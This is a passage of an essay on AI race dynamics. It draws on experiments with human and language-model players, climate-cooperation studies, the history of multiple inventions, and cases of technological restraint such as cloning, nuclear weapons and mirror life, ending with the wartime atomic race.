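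People hardly responded to this difference. They chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time at both levels, and 64 per cent when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. At the highest level, a winner who played like the average participant would have lost everything about half the time.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would play more safely at 90 per cent than at 60, and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would be related to how often they chose Unsafe. The results supported neither. The researchers added the 10 per cent level later, and its difference from the other two is statistically significant in a simple comparison. But they ran the three levels in different months with rather different people. South Africans made up 69 per cent of the players at the 10 per cent level and 23 per cent at the 60 per cent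 level. The difference is no longer significant when the analysis accounts for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk.

Choosing Unsafe was not always reckless, because a single Unsafe choice is enough to win by half a step against someone who always plays Safe. In a nine-round race at the 90 per cent level, that choice carries a 10 per cent chance of a setback but raises expected earnings from £1.18 to about £1.99. Always playing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium once players can vary their choices.

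### What made players choose Unsafe

The remaining findings are exploratory: Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after their predictions had failed. In the clearest one, they estimate that a player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the opponent played Safe would have about a 70 per cent chance of choosing it after the opponent played Unsafe. This looks like the mutual reaction that a trust dilemma would produce. In another analysis, which allows some pairs to be more aggressive than others throughout, the link between the opponent's choice and the player's is less than half as strong and narrowly misses statistical significance.

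The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind was associated with a higher chance of choosing Unsafe, for example 57 rather than 50 per cent. This result is barely significant (*p* = 0.048), and is no longer significant if the analysis leaves out the player's first choice. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated association is reversed, with players who were ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, race position had no clear effect.

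Falling behind could still affect players' choices even if these figures don't show it. Choosing Unsafe moves a player forward, so players who prefer it tend to be ahead. Researchers would have to assign players to the lead or the rear at random to separate the effect of position from that preference.

Players who opened with Unsafe were also somewhat more likely to choose it later. In the fullest analysis, the rates were about 55 per cent for these players and 50 per cent for the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. All the measured factors together explain only a small part of the variation in what people did.

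From this, Fernández Domingos and Han conclude that policy should reduce competitive pressure, not only the risks that individuals take. (Han had funding from the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit that called for a prohibition on ASI.) But they acknowledge that they kept the competitive structure constant. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win. No group developed the technology alone or for a smaller prize, so the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

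The design also leaves out most of what makes an AI race dangerous to other people. A setback hurt only the winner, and nobody could lose more than a few pounds. Players could not talk, make an agreement or punish anyone for breaking one. They also could not pause, because even choosing Safe moved the technology forward and every race ended with a winner or a tie. The experiment can therefore provide some evidence about how carefully people race, but not about whether they would have agreed not to race.

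### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, with the same steps, prize, hidden length and levels of risk. Fernández Domingos and Han also worked on this study. Each model played against a copy of itself, and the researchers compared the first five rounds with those of the human players.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
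|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

A seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

The models reacted to risk very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost always when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90 per cent. This is roughly the best strategy, given the payoffs, for a player who expects its rival to reason the same way, and Claude Opus 5 reacted to risk far more strongly than people did. Gemini 3 Flash went from 100 per cent Unsafe at the lowest risk to 54 per cent at the highest. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe between 12 and 15 per cent of the time at all three risk levels. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but the opponent's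 last move, which was the best predictor of people's choices, did little to predict the model's.

People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of one model did. A program that grouped similar sequences of play found eleven common patterns. The humans showed all eleven, while every run of Claude Opus 5 fell into one of two patterns and 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into one of three.

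This matters if governments or companies ask such systems for advice during a race. Ten human advisers would probably disagree, and someone would have to argue for a decision, whereas ten copies of one model may all give the same answer. Asking more copies therefore adds little protection against a mistake. Rival laboratories that all consulted the same cautious model might more easily predict each other's restraint, but if the model nearly always chose Unsafe, its advice could start a race that their own staff would have avoided.

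The advice could also depend on how the person asking describes the client. When Pham and colleagues told models to represent an executive with a high appetite for risk instead of a very low one, Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. In people, measured appetite for risk had almost no relation to how they played. A minister who asks a model for the opinion of a "bold" adviser may therefore get a recommendation that mostly reflects the word "bold".

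How a model plays a game for imaginary points is still weak evidence of what it would advise a government to do. The models also may not have followed the game. Pham and colleagues tested whether a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which is not one of the seven, could do so. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly in only 22 per cent of tests and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17 per cent. They also presented the same game to it through several stories, with the letters P and Q replacing Safe and Unsafe. The story changed the share of Unsafe choices by up to 34 percentage points, but only when P stood for Safe.

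Most of the models in the comparison with humans are small, cheap versions. A larger model such as Claude Opus 5 might do much better on such tests, but the comparison does not show that it would. Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, and neither of the two models they tested became steadily more reckless as the number of rivals grew. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of players, so these races cannot isolate the effect of more competitors.

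### A shared catastrophe whose threshold nobody knows

Everyone in these races knew the odds of a setback, and only the winner could suffer one. The best experiments on a danger that is shared and uncertain come from research on climate change. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany into groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate, so the results may apply to other dangers that people can avoid only by acting together.

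Each student could give up to 20 poker chips to a common project. The first ten cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip given returned €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group gave fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. Before deciding how many chips to give, each student proposed a target for the group and made a non-binding pledge of a personal contribution, and everyone saw these figures.

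In the simplest version, the threshold was 150 chips, or 15 from each student. Eight of the ten groups reached it. In each of the two groups that failed, one member gave far less than promised.

Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm, as all ten groups reached the threshold when the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Groups did far worse when the threshold was uncertain and could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, with every value equally likely. The average group gave 77 chips. Nine of the ten groups were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 per cent chance of it. When both the loss and the threshold were uncertain, seven groups were certain to suffer the loss and the other three had at least an 80 per cent chance of it. A computerised spinning wheel then picked the thresholds, and all 20 groups that had faced an uncertain threshold suffered the loss.

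A student's own incentives explain the difference. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have given 135 between them. The student's fifteenth chip costs €1 and prevents a €15 loss. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip within that range lowers the chance of the loss by only 1 percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the student, or €0.20 with the €0.05 return, which is less than the €1 the chip costs. The chip is worth €2 to the ten students together, and they would all gain if everyone gave 20. Uncertainty about the threshold turns a trust dilemma into a prisoner's dilemma.

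By the same reasoning, a little uncertainty should be harmless. If the range of possible thresholds is *R* chips wide, one more chip is worth 15/*R* + 0.05 euros to the student who gives it. This is more than €1 when *R* is below about 15.8. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested this prediction with 300 more students and three narrower ranges. The table combines both studies.

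| Threshold (chips) | Loss | Average group contribution | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 151 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 156 | 10 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | €15 | 154 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | €15 | 117 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | €15 | 113 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 77 | 0 of 10 | 18% |
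| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 80 | 0 of 10 | 25% |

When the threshold lay between 145 and 155, the six groups that were not certain to avoid the loss still had a 30 to 80 per cent chance of avoiding it. When it lay between 140 and 160, no group had any chance, because even the most generous group contributed only 139. Behaviour changed sharply close to the predicted point. However, the results do not prove that a narrow range is harmless. Only half as many groups were certain to avoid the loss as when the threshold was known, and a study with ten groups in each version could easily miss a real difference.

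In these experiments, uncertainty about danger destroyed cooperation only when people didn't know how far the group could go before disaster struck. Much of the uncertainty about AI is of this kind, since nobody knows which capabilities would make a system impossible to control. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, by contrast, firms know where the safety threshold is and can stay level with it. If the threshold could be anywhere in a wide range, a firm might take one more step because it doubted that the step would make any difference.

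Partial progress in measuring the danger might not help. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 removes four-fifths of the uncertainty, but every group still failed. Barrett and Dannenberg argue that when uncertainty is this large, cooperation needs enforcement. They cite the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that stay outside it. A warning about an uncertain threshold may still be better than none. The later paper *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups facing no threshold.

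Players in these games are tempted to let others contribute, but they are not in a race, because nobody wins a prize by holding back chips and no group has a leader with more to gain than the rest. A prize would presumably make cooperation harder. On the other hand, the students decided only once, so they could not watch one another and respond, as firms do in some race models to keep each other in check. Unlike the players in the AI race, the students could exchange pledges, but they could not enforce them.

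The stakes also matter more here than in most experiments, because people can cooperate under more uncertainty when they have more to lose. By Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, a loss of €100 instead of €15 would raise the limit on that uncertainty from about 16 chips to 105. Even a range of 100 to 200 would then leave each student with a selfish reason to give, provided the others did. A catastrophe that threatened human survival might therefore lead governments to cooperate under far more uncertainty than these students could handle. But this assumes that governments would respond to the size of the danger as the formula predicts, and players in the AI race experiment hardly changed their behaviour when the maximum risk rose from 60 to 90 per cent.

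## Inventions made and technologies held back

Players in a laboratory game can lose a few pounds, but inventors and governments have faced much larger stakes, and both sides of the dispute can cite what they did. Inventors who had never heard of one another have often arrived at the same device at about the same time, as if it would have been invented no matter who was alive. But people have also left some technologies undeveloped long after they could have built them.

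### Several inventors at once

In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process that smelters still use to make aluminium. They dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through the mixture. Barnett and colleagues cite this simultaneous discovery as evidence that people discover technologies instead of choosing them. They also cite the jet engine and the telephone. Hans von Ohain in Germany and Frank Whittle in Britain first ran their jet engines within about a month of each other in 1937. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed a patent application for a telephone, and later that day Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing almost the same design.

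In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 such cases under the title "Are Inventions Inevitable?". Kelly (2010) quotes their example of the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" According to AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, but that nobody can know it in advance.

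The sociologist Robert K. Merton made the boldest version of the claim in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes him as proposing that all discoveries are in principle "multiples", meaning that people make them independently more than once. A discovery made only once is then the exception that needs explaining. Merton used the example of Henry Cavendish, an English scientist who left many of his results unpublished. Other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his, so Merton argued that the discoveries had not depended on Cavendish's particular mind.

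If this is right, invention needs very little foresight. If Hall had died in childhood, Héroult would still have made cheap aluminium possible in the same year, and neither man had to foresee its use in airliners. Some inventions are even made by accident. Nautilus' *Is discovery inevitable or serendipitous* describes how a man named Benedictus stumbled on shatterproof glass, put it away in a cupboard, and took it out again only when the growing car market had created a use for it.

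Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and an appreciable number of investigators have turned their attention to the problem. The second condition may require some foresight, because investigators choose their problems partly by guessing what a solution would be worth.

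### What chance would produce

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton asked whether luck alone could produce the lists of multiples. If many researchers each have a small, independent chance of making a particular discovery in a given period, the number who make it follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of exactly *k* discoveries is then e^(−µ) × µᵏ / *k*!, where µ is the average number. In *Abstracts 1-199*, a collection of summaries of his papers, Simonton reports that this distribution accounts for almost all the variation in the lists compiled by Merton and by Ogburn and Thomas.

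We can estimate the share of possible discoveries that nobody makes from the ratio of triples (discoveries made three times) to doubles in a list of discoveries. In a Poisson distribution that ratio is µ/3, where µ is the average number of times each possible discovery is made, so a list with about 27 triples for every 100 doubles implies that µ is 0.8. The share that nobody makes is then e^(−0.8), or 45 per cent. Another 36 per cent are made once and 19 per cent more than once.

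On these figures, a historian could fill a book with multiples even though people missed nearly half of the discoveries they could have made in the period. Simonton concluded that scientific and technical advance is largely indeterminate, and that luck counts equally against the "great genius" theory and the theory that society makes discoveries inevitable. In a later test on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, he found the most support for chance, followed by the spirit of the times.

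Multiples therefore do not show that discoveries are inevitable, but Simonton's model does not show that they are avoidable either. Suppose instead that every possible discovery is certain to be made eventually, and that everyone else stops looking once they hear that the first discoverer has succeeded. The only other discoverers are then those who finish before they hear the news. If there are on average 0.53 of these per discovery, the results are as follows.

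| Times a discovery is made | Chance model, µ = 0.8 | Discovery certain, others stop on hearing of it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 45% | 0% |
| Once | 36% | 59% |
| Twice | 14% | 31% |
| Three times | 4% | 8% |
| Four or more | 1% | 2% |

In both columns, about three-quarters of the multiples are doubles and a fifth are triples. Someone with only the list of multiples could hardly tell the two processes apart, although one leaves 45 per cent of discoveries unmade and the other leaves none. Counting the discoveries made only once would help, but nobody has a complete count.

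The lists may also give too high a value for µ. Simonton thought that historians overlook many multiples, especially those with few discoverers. If they had missed half of the doubles and none of the triples, the true µ would be 0.4 instead of 0.8, and 67 per cent of possible discoveries would go unmade.

A discovery that nobody makes in one period may still be made in the next. If 45 per cent of the remaining discoveries go unmade in each period, fewer than 2 per cent are left after five periods. Like a constant yearly chance, Simonton's model therefore undermines only claims that a discovery will be made by a particular date.

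### How often an idea has a second discoverer

A more basic defect of all these lists is that nobody recorded how many ideas the compilers looked through to find their examples. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* gathers studies that do have such a total. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 scientists, 1.2 per cent said that somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were on average halfway through their projects, the chance of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Structural biologists deposit almost every new protein structure in a shared databank before publication, and more than one team had independently worked on 2.9 per cent of the proteins there. For American patents the figure was only about 0.02 per cent, judging by official disputes over who had invented something first.

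Clancy uses these figures to estimate what would happen if a discoverer gave up. If somebody else has a 3 per cent chance each year of publishing the idea, the chance that nobody does so within 20 years is 54 per cent, which implies that most papers and patents would have no replacement in that time.

Important inventions often occur to more than one person. *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* examines about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from a Wikipedia timeline. For 105 of them, more than one person had made a serious attempt or at least described a mechanism that could plausibly have worked. For 72, or 38 per cent of the total, more than one person succeeded or came close. Seven men in four countries, for example, discovered stainless steel without knowing of one another.

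The timeline contains only inventions that somebody made, so these percentages cannot measure how many equally promising ones nobody made. Simonton's model gives a rough estimate. If 38 per cent of successful inventions had more than one inventor, µ would be about 0.9, and about 41 per cent of the possible inventions would be missing from the timeline. The other model is also consistent with the 190 entries, and under it none would be missing.

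Clancy's explanation for the difference between important and ordinary ideas bears directly on foresight. Ideas that people can see will matter attract many researchers, so one of them is likely to succeed if another fails. At a 10 per cent yearly chance of discovery, the chance that nobody succeeds in 20 years falls to 12 per cent. Ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards attract few researchers, and the world may wait a long time for them. (*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* is less worried about these, because its timeline includes some of them and still shows many multiples, but it does not count them separately.)

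Inventors don't need to foresee the consequences of their inventions, but several are much more likely to invent the same thing independently if they share a roughly correct idea of what would be valuable. Such an idea was easy to form when people already faced the problem, as with steel that rusted and miners' lamps that set off explosions. Full automation resembles these cases, since every employer already knows what wages cost. ASI resembles them less, because its value depends on whether anyone could control it.

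The cost of an attempt also matters. Hall did his experiments in a woodshed at his family's home in Ohio, and when attempts cost so little, thousands of people can try even if most of them fail. Barnett and colleagues' example of GPT-4 suggests that a well-funded company can also move quickly, but this is only one case, and it involves the next model in a series that was already working.

### The nearest thing to a second run of history

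*Progression of the Inevitable* points out that to prove a technology was inevitable, one would have to rerun history and get the same result. Societies that developed apart are the closest substitute. Barnett and colleagues observe that when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had been separated for more than 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, cities laid out on a grid, the concept of zero, tax officials and professional armies.

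In *Technocalvinism*, a reply to their essay, Drago gives the example of the wheel, which the Aztecs put on children's toys but did not use for transport, although handcarts need no draught animals. He also mentions Roman concrete, which people lost the ability to make for nearly two thousand years, and large regions that never developed states. He concludes that societies do not always invent the best available solution, or use it once they have it. The wheel partly supports the other side, however, because the Aztecs did invent it. They failed to adopt it for transport, and competitive pressure is supposed to work mainly on adoption.

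Modern science has split in two at least twice. During the First World War, scientists in the Allied countries and the Central Powers largely stopped reading one another's journals. Clancy reports a study that found the subjects of their papers grew steadily less alike until the war ended, although the two sides might have kept making the same discoveries in parallel. The Cold War separation lasted longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis worked on one problem for 20 years and asked everyone in the country who might help before he learned that Soviet mathematicians had worked extensively on such problems.

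Twenty years is a long time when the dispute is about whether ASI will arrive within ten. But the two sides did not end up with fundamentally different mathematics, and Clancy's summary that the trunk of human knowledge is robust but the positions of its branches are not seems fair. Part of the disagreement about ASI is whether it belongs to the trunk or the branches.

### Human cloning

Evidence about technologies people have declined to build is harder to collect, because such technologies leave few patents and no products. Human cloning is the usual example.

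In February 1997, scientists at the Roslin Institute in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned from an adult's cell. She was the only lamb from 277 attempts. Later that year, UNESCO, the United Nations' cultural and scientific agency, adopted a declaration against cloning people. Many governments later banned human cloning, though the United States never passed a federal ban.

Several people promised to clone a human being anyway. Richard Seed, a physicist in Chicago, announced in January 1998 that he would do it, and a company called Clonaid claimed at the end of 2002 that it had, but never produced proof. Nobody has yet proved that they cloned a human. The obstacle is probably no longer purely technical. In 2018 a team in Shanghai reported the first two monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, though it had needed 79 embryos and 21 surrogate mothers.

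The people who held back from cloning humans knew a good deal about both its danger and its value. Cloned animals often died before or soon after birth, so it was clear that an attempt to clone a person would probably harm the child. The benefit was small. A few infertile or bereaved parents might have wanted a clone, but no country would have become richer or stronger by allowing it. Because people lost little by abstaining, they could do so without trusting others to abstain too.

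Cloning is therefore poor evidence about technologies that offer a large prize, as Barnett and colleagues say. It is slightly better evidence against the idea that whatever is possible gets done because someone will always want to do it. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did break a closely related taboo by editing the genes of human embryos, and in 2018 he announced the birth of twins from them. A Chinese court sent him to prison, and no rush of imitators followed. A taboo can evidently survive one violation when the violator gains nothing that others feel they must match.

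### Nuclear weapons after 1963

Nuclear weapons are the case that Barnett and colleagues themselves call the "true test", since nothing else does what they do.

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy told a press conference that he was haunted by the feeling that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. Today there are nine. South Africa is the only country to have built its own weapons and then given them up. About 30 states have at some time at least explored the option, by the political scientist Philipp Bleek's count, and most of them stopped.

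Kennedy said nuclear weapons would spread "unless we are successful" in preventing it, though his remark is often retold as a failed forecast. Later American presidents worked hard to prevent it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, with inspections of civilian nuclear plants, and in the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up their weapons programmes. A warning of this kind can be sound even if the event never happens, which makes it difficult to judge afterwards.

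Unlike the scientists who refrained from cloning, governments that gave up nuclear weapons knew they were giving up something valuable. Hiroshima had shown that the bomb worked and what it would do to a city. But a government did not know whether its neighbours were building one, so the trust dilemma fits this case rather well. Argentina and Brazil each had a nuclear programme that the other regarded with suspicion. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's facilities, and neither has built a bomb. Better information about the rival made restraint easier, as it does in *Racing to Ruin* when news of a stop arrives quickly.

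Other states chose not to build nuclear weapons for reasons that had less to do with trust. American protection reduced West Germany's and Japan's need for their own bombs. Sweden had no such guarantee, but its government decided in the 1960s that a bomb would cost too much and make the country a target.

Both sides can cite the history of nuclear weapons because they are making different claims. If "inevitable" means that somebody will build a technology, nuclear weapons are a clear failure of prevention, and Pakistan and North Korea have shown that even a poor country can succeed if it is determined enough. But the same history is strong evidence against the claim that no competitor can safely abstain, because dozens of countries with the money and skill to build nuclear weapons have gone without them for half a century.

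Which claim matters for AI depends on what one fears. For the loss of jobs in a particular country, it matters a great deal whether that country can abstain. For an ASI that escapes control, one builder is enough. Restraint over the bomb also began only after several states had it, so it offers no example of the first builder holding back. (The wartime decision to build it was made under a mistaken belief about Germany.)

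### Mirror life

Biologists have recently tried to stop the development of mirror bacteria before anyone creates one. Many of the molecules of life come in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands, and living things use only one of them. For example, all known organisms build their proteins from "left-handed" amino acids. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

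In December 2024, the synthetic biologist Kate Adamala and 37 colleagues argued in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science*, that nobody should create a mirror bacterium, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria, unless compelling new evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems recognise bacteria partly by the shape of their molecules and might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check might fail to detect it too. If it found enough food, it could then spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it. Adamala, the article's first author, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave the work up.

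The group thought that a mirror cell was at least ten years away, so its members had no accident to learn from and no organism to test. They relied on reasoning about how immunity works. They could judge the value of mirror life with more confidence. Mirror molecules may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make those molecules without making a living cell.

Agreeing not to create mirror life has been easier than agreeing where research towards it should stop. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss, among other things, which steps towards a mirror cell researchers should avoid. A mirror-image version of the ribosome, which assembles proteins, would be useful for making drugs but would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. Some chemists worry that broad restrictions would stop harmless work. In January 2026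 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which sets the Doomsday Clock, listed mirror life among the world's gravest dangers and noted that governments still had no common plan for it.

The voluntary norm against making mirror bacteria is the best case so far of people holding back because they foresaw a danger, and it contradicts the idea that people act only after a disaster. But the norm is very recent and has been easy to keep. A decade from now, the last steps toward making the bacteria may be cheap enough for a single laboratory, and a norm kept by a few dozen specialists will then be harder to maintain. The incentives to break it are also weak. Nobody expects to grow rich or win a war with mirror bacteria, and few governments want a weapon that would kill their own population. By contrast, many people who fear ASI also believe that a controlled one would be worth more than anything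 else on earth.

### Other temptations resisted

Famous cases alone may give a false idea of how common restraint is. The research group AI Impacts has collected examples of what it calls resisted technological temptations, technologies that people slowed or did not pursue although they seemed to offer a lot. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), by the group's co-founder Katja Grace, lists many, including gene drives (which spread a chosen gene through a wild population), geoengineering, genetic changes to human embryos, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine.

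One of her examples is a vaccine against group A streptococcus, bacteria that kill about half a million people a year. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule kept such vaccines out of use from 1979 until 2005, after an early trial raised fears that they could cause the rheumatic fever they were meant to prevent. The vaccine's value was large and fairly well known, and the evidence of danger was weak. A profitable product was not made because the rule blocked it and nobody with enough influence fought the rule.

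Researchers working on recombinant DNA, the technique of joining genes from different organisms, stopped some experiments in 1974 because they did not know how dangerous the results might be. Within about two years they had learned enough to resume under safety rules, and the fears turned out to be exaggerated.

Grace's list is useful against anyone who says that people never leave money on the table. It cannot give a rate of success. She went looking for cases of restraint, much as Ogburn and Thomas went looking for multiples, and nobody knows how many tempting technologies there were in total. The list also mixes long delays, national rules and near-complete abstention. Most of the examples share a feature with cloning, in that a country which held back did not thereby put itself at the mercy of one that went ahead. Nuclear weapons are unusual in combining a large military advantage with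 widespread restraint. (Biological weapons might be a second case, if the states that renounced them had all kept their word.)

### Testing the reply in advance

The Mechanize argument applies only to technologies that offer quick, overwhelming advantages and have no good substitute, so cloning and nuclear power do not contradict it.

Drago objects that this makes the position impossible to refute, because its defenders can decide whether an advantage was decisive by looking at what people ended up building. He calls the position "technocalvinism", after John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved. He also notices that the claim shrinks in the course of the essay. It begins with technologies in general, which are supposed to appear soon after they become possible, and ends with the few that nobody can afford to refuse. (Drago has a stake as well. He co-founded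 Workshop Labs, a start-up that wants to build AI to help people compete with the automation that Mechanize sells.)

The objection is partly right. We can see how far it holds by asking what someone applying the Mechanize rule at the time would have predicted.

The rule fits the case of human cloning, since it would not have predicted a race and none occurred. In 1997 anyone could have pointed out that a cloned baby takes about 20 years to become a useful adult, and that a country full of clones would have no obvious advantage over its neighbours.

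Nuclear power fits the rule less well. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted that people's children would have electricity too cheap to meter. Someone who believed him would have counted nuclear power among the technologies with overwhelming advantages. Coal and gas turned out to be good substitutes only because reactors proved expensive, partly as a result of the safety rules that governments imposed. So the price difference that is supposed to explain why restraint was possible was partly a product of the restraint. France, which had little coal or gas of its own, built many reactors, as the rule would suggest. But contrary to the rule, Germany closed its last three in April 2023, a year after the war in Ukraine had made gas scarce and very expensive.

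If the rule is meant to cover every competitor, it fails for nuclear weapons, since anyone applying it in 1963 would have expected roughly the spread that Kennedy feared. A defender can answer that American protection served as a substitute for Japan and West Germany. That may be true, but nobody would have thought beforehand to list a treaty as a "substitute" for a bomb. And if another government's promise can count as a substitute, then diplomats can create substitutes, and the rule describes one way people succeed in holding a technology back rather than showing that they are powerless to do so.

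Drago makes a similar point about energy. For a long time fossil fuels had no good substitute. Governments and investors then spent decades paying for solar and wind power while it was still uneconomic, until it could compete on price. He calls this differential technological development, which means deliberately speeding up a safer technology so that it arrives in time to replace a more harmful one. His estimate that renewables produce close to half of electricity is somewhat optimistic, since the worldwide share is nearer a third. The world also still burns about as much coal as it ever has. The example shows that people can develop competitors to a harmful technology, which is a weaker form of control than preventing it.

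He thinks AI had such a history too. Wealthy donors founded OpenAI as a non-profit without expecting a return, and Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, when secrecy might have been more profitable. In his view these choices brought general intelligence decades closer. Barnett and colleagues could accept that and still argue that somebody else would have got there later. But if a few decisions can bring the date forward by decades, other decisions could presumably have left it where it was, and a difference of decades is most of what people are asking about when they ask whether ASI is inevitable in their lifetime.

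Drago's remaining argument is weaker. He says that people who truly thought their cause inevitable would not need to recruit for it, and compares Mechanize to Marx, who called the revolution a law of history and still wrote a pamphlet to bring it about. But people can consistently try to speed up something they already expect to happen, and Mechanize says openly that it wants to do this.

The rule can be tested in advance when the speed and size of an advantage are already visible, as they were for cloning. For AI tools that save firms money this year, it supports a fairly confident prediction that a government trying to keep them out would probably fail or fall behind. Applying the rule to ASI requires knowing three things that nobody knows: how soon ASI would benefit its owner, whether narrower and safer systems could do most of the same work, and whether the owner would still control it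 afterwards.

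## Arms races run on wrong estimates of the rival

Governments have entered arms races knowing little about how valuable a weapon would be, and sometimes with false beliefs about what the other side was doing. The United States started building the atomic bomb because it wrongly feared that Germany was building one. It later prepared to catch up with a Soviet missile force that hardly existed. After the United States stopped making biological weapons, Soviet officials told their scientists that the Americans were still making them in secret.

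### The German bomb

From 1939, émigré physicists of Jewish descent, such as Leo Szilard in the United States and Rudolf Peierls in Britain, feared that Germany would be the first to build an atomic bomb. Their reasons were good but their information was poor. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission at the end of 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the leading physicists of the century. In June 1942 Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be dropping atomic bombs on the United States in 1943, a year before the American bomb was due. Compton had seen no intelligence about German work. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and might have started earlier. (He was also arguing for a faster American project, which the warning helped.)

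He correctly judged what the Germans knew, but he was wrong about what they would do. They had concluded that a bomb would take an immense industrial effort, that Germany could not manage this during the war, and that the Americans were very unlikely to manage it either. By the end of 1942, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb*, they had decided that a bomb project would probably fail, and they continued only with small-scale research.

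The Americans raced because they overestimated the Germans, and the Germans held back partly because they underestimated the Americans. This is evidence against the view that competition alone forces rivals to build a decisive weapon. Germany was fighting a world war and had the necessary physics, but its scientists were pessimistic about what the weapon would cost.

American fears of a German atomic bomb faded slowly. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the Germans were making no real progress toward one. General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, replied in January 1944 that he agreed a German weapon was unlikely but could not treat the matter as settled while any evidence pointed the other way.

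This makes sense as insurance. If a German monopoly on the bomb would have been 50 times as bad as the cost of finishing the American one, and an American bomb would have prevented that harm, Groves should have continued as long as the chance of a hidden German project was above 2 per cent. Even excellent intelligence that lowered his estimate from 40 per cent to 5 per cent would not have changed his decision.

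Groves also sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe with the advancing armies to find out what the Germans had done. Its scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, later recalled that documents found in Strasbourg in November 1944 proved that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in research on reactors. He pointed out in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* that this was eight months before the first American test. The Allies fully confirmed the finding in the spring of 1945, when they captured the German scientists and their equipment.

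By then the Americans in charge had other reasons to continue. Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with Germany, but in June he spoke of that race in the past tense. In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who worked on the bomb at Los Alamos, remembers Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets.

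Rotblat stayed on the Manhattan Project for some months because, as he says in *Joseph Rotblat*, he could not rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to the bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that they had given up trying to build one, he resigned, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The physicist John Holdren, in *Retrospective*, calls him the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds.

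Rotblat asked why others who had joined out of fear of Germany did not leave too. The most common answer was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most of the scientists had no moral scruples about the work. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and in August the United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan, which had no atomic bombs of its own.

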